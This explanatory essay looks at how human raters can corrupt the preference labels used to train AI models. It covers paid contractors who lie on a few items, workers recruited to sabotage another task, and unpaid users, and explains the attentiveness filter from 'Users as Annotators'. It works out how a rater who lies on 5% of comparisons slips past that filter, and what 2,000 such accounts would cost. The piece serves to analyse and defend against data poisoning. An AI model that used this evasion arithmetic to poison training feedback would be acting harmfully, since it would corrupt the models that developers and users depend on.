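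Suppose the contractor chose at random half the time and picked the worse answer the other half. Under output agreement, they would match an honest peer on 41% of labels instead of 68%, and lose about 40% of their pay. The drop in agreement would be obvious after 100 labels. A targeted attacker, who lies on only a few items, is much harder to catch.

Raters who want only money can also be hired by someone with another aim. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) used one job to recruit crowd workers to attack another, and roughly a third were willing to help.

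The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that corrupting raters are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 contractors each lie on one topic, and that an audit has a 1% chance of exposing each of them. The audit will find nobody 37% of the time. With no attackers it would always find nobody, so a clean result is only 2.7 times as likely as with 100. Even auditors who notice the false labels may attribute them to carelessness or honest disagreement, and a company that did identify a saboteur would have little reason to announce it. Contractors who use chatbots, by contrast, often leave traces in their writing, so the number of dismissals can't show the relative frequency of the two kinds of misconduct.

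### Users who rate for free

Companies also collect labels from people they don't pay. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The threat of losing pay can't discourage these users from lying, or from clicking at random to get on with the conversation. Test questions are also impractical because users ask their own questions, though users are often the best judges of the answers.

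The filter in *Users as Annotators* takes the place of payment, and judges users by how often they prefer the stronger of two models. The probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where μ is how often a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. The company can estimate μ by having its own experts label a few dozen comparisons. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. A statistical algorithm estimates each user's η, and the company discards the labels of the least attentive.

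The method was tested on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. With μ at 0.74, a model trained on all the labels beat the original model 60% of the time, and one trained only on labels from the most attentive 80% of users beat it 64% of the time. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive users no longer had a favourite.

None of the simulated users was hostile. The filter should still catch someone who always picks the worse answer, since it would assign them the lowest possible attentiveness, zero. But an attentive user who lies on only 5% of comparisons picks the stronger model 71.6% of the time, which corresponds to an η of 0.9. The filter would almost certainly keep this user's labels.

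Hiding this way does take more work. If each account makes 50 comparisons and lies in 5% of them, an attacker needs 2,000 accounts to supply the 5,000 false labels that would have cost paid raters $180 at the original stake. Those accounts also have to make 95,000 honest comparisons, which may be easy for an attacker who can automate them. *Users as Annotators* suggests rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges. This would give users something to lose, but it would also attract people who rate only for the points.
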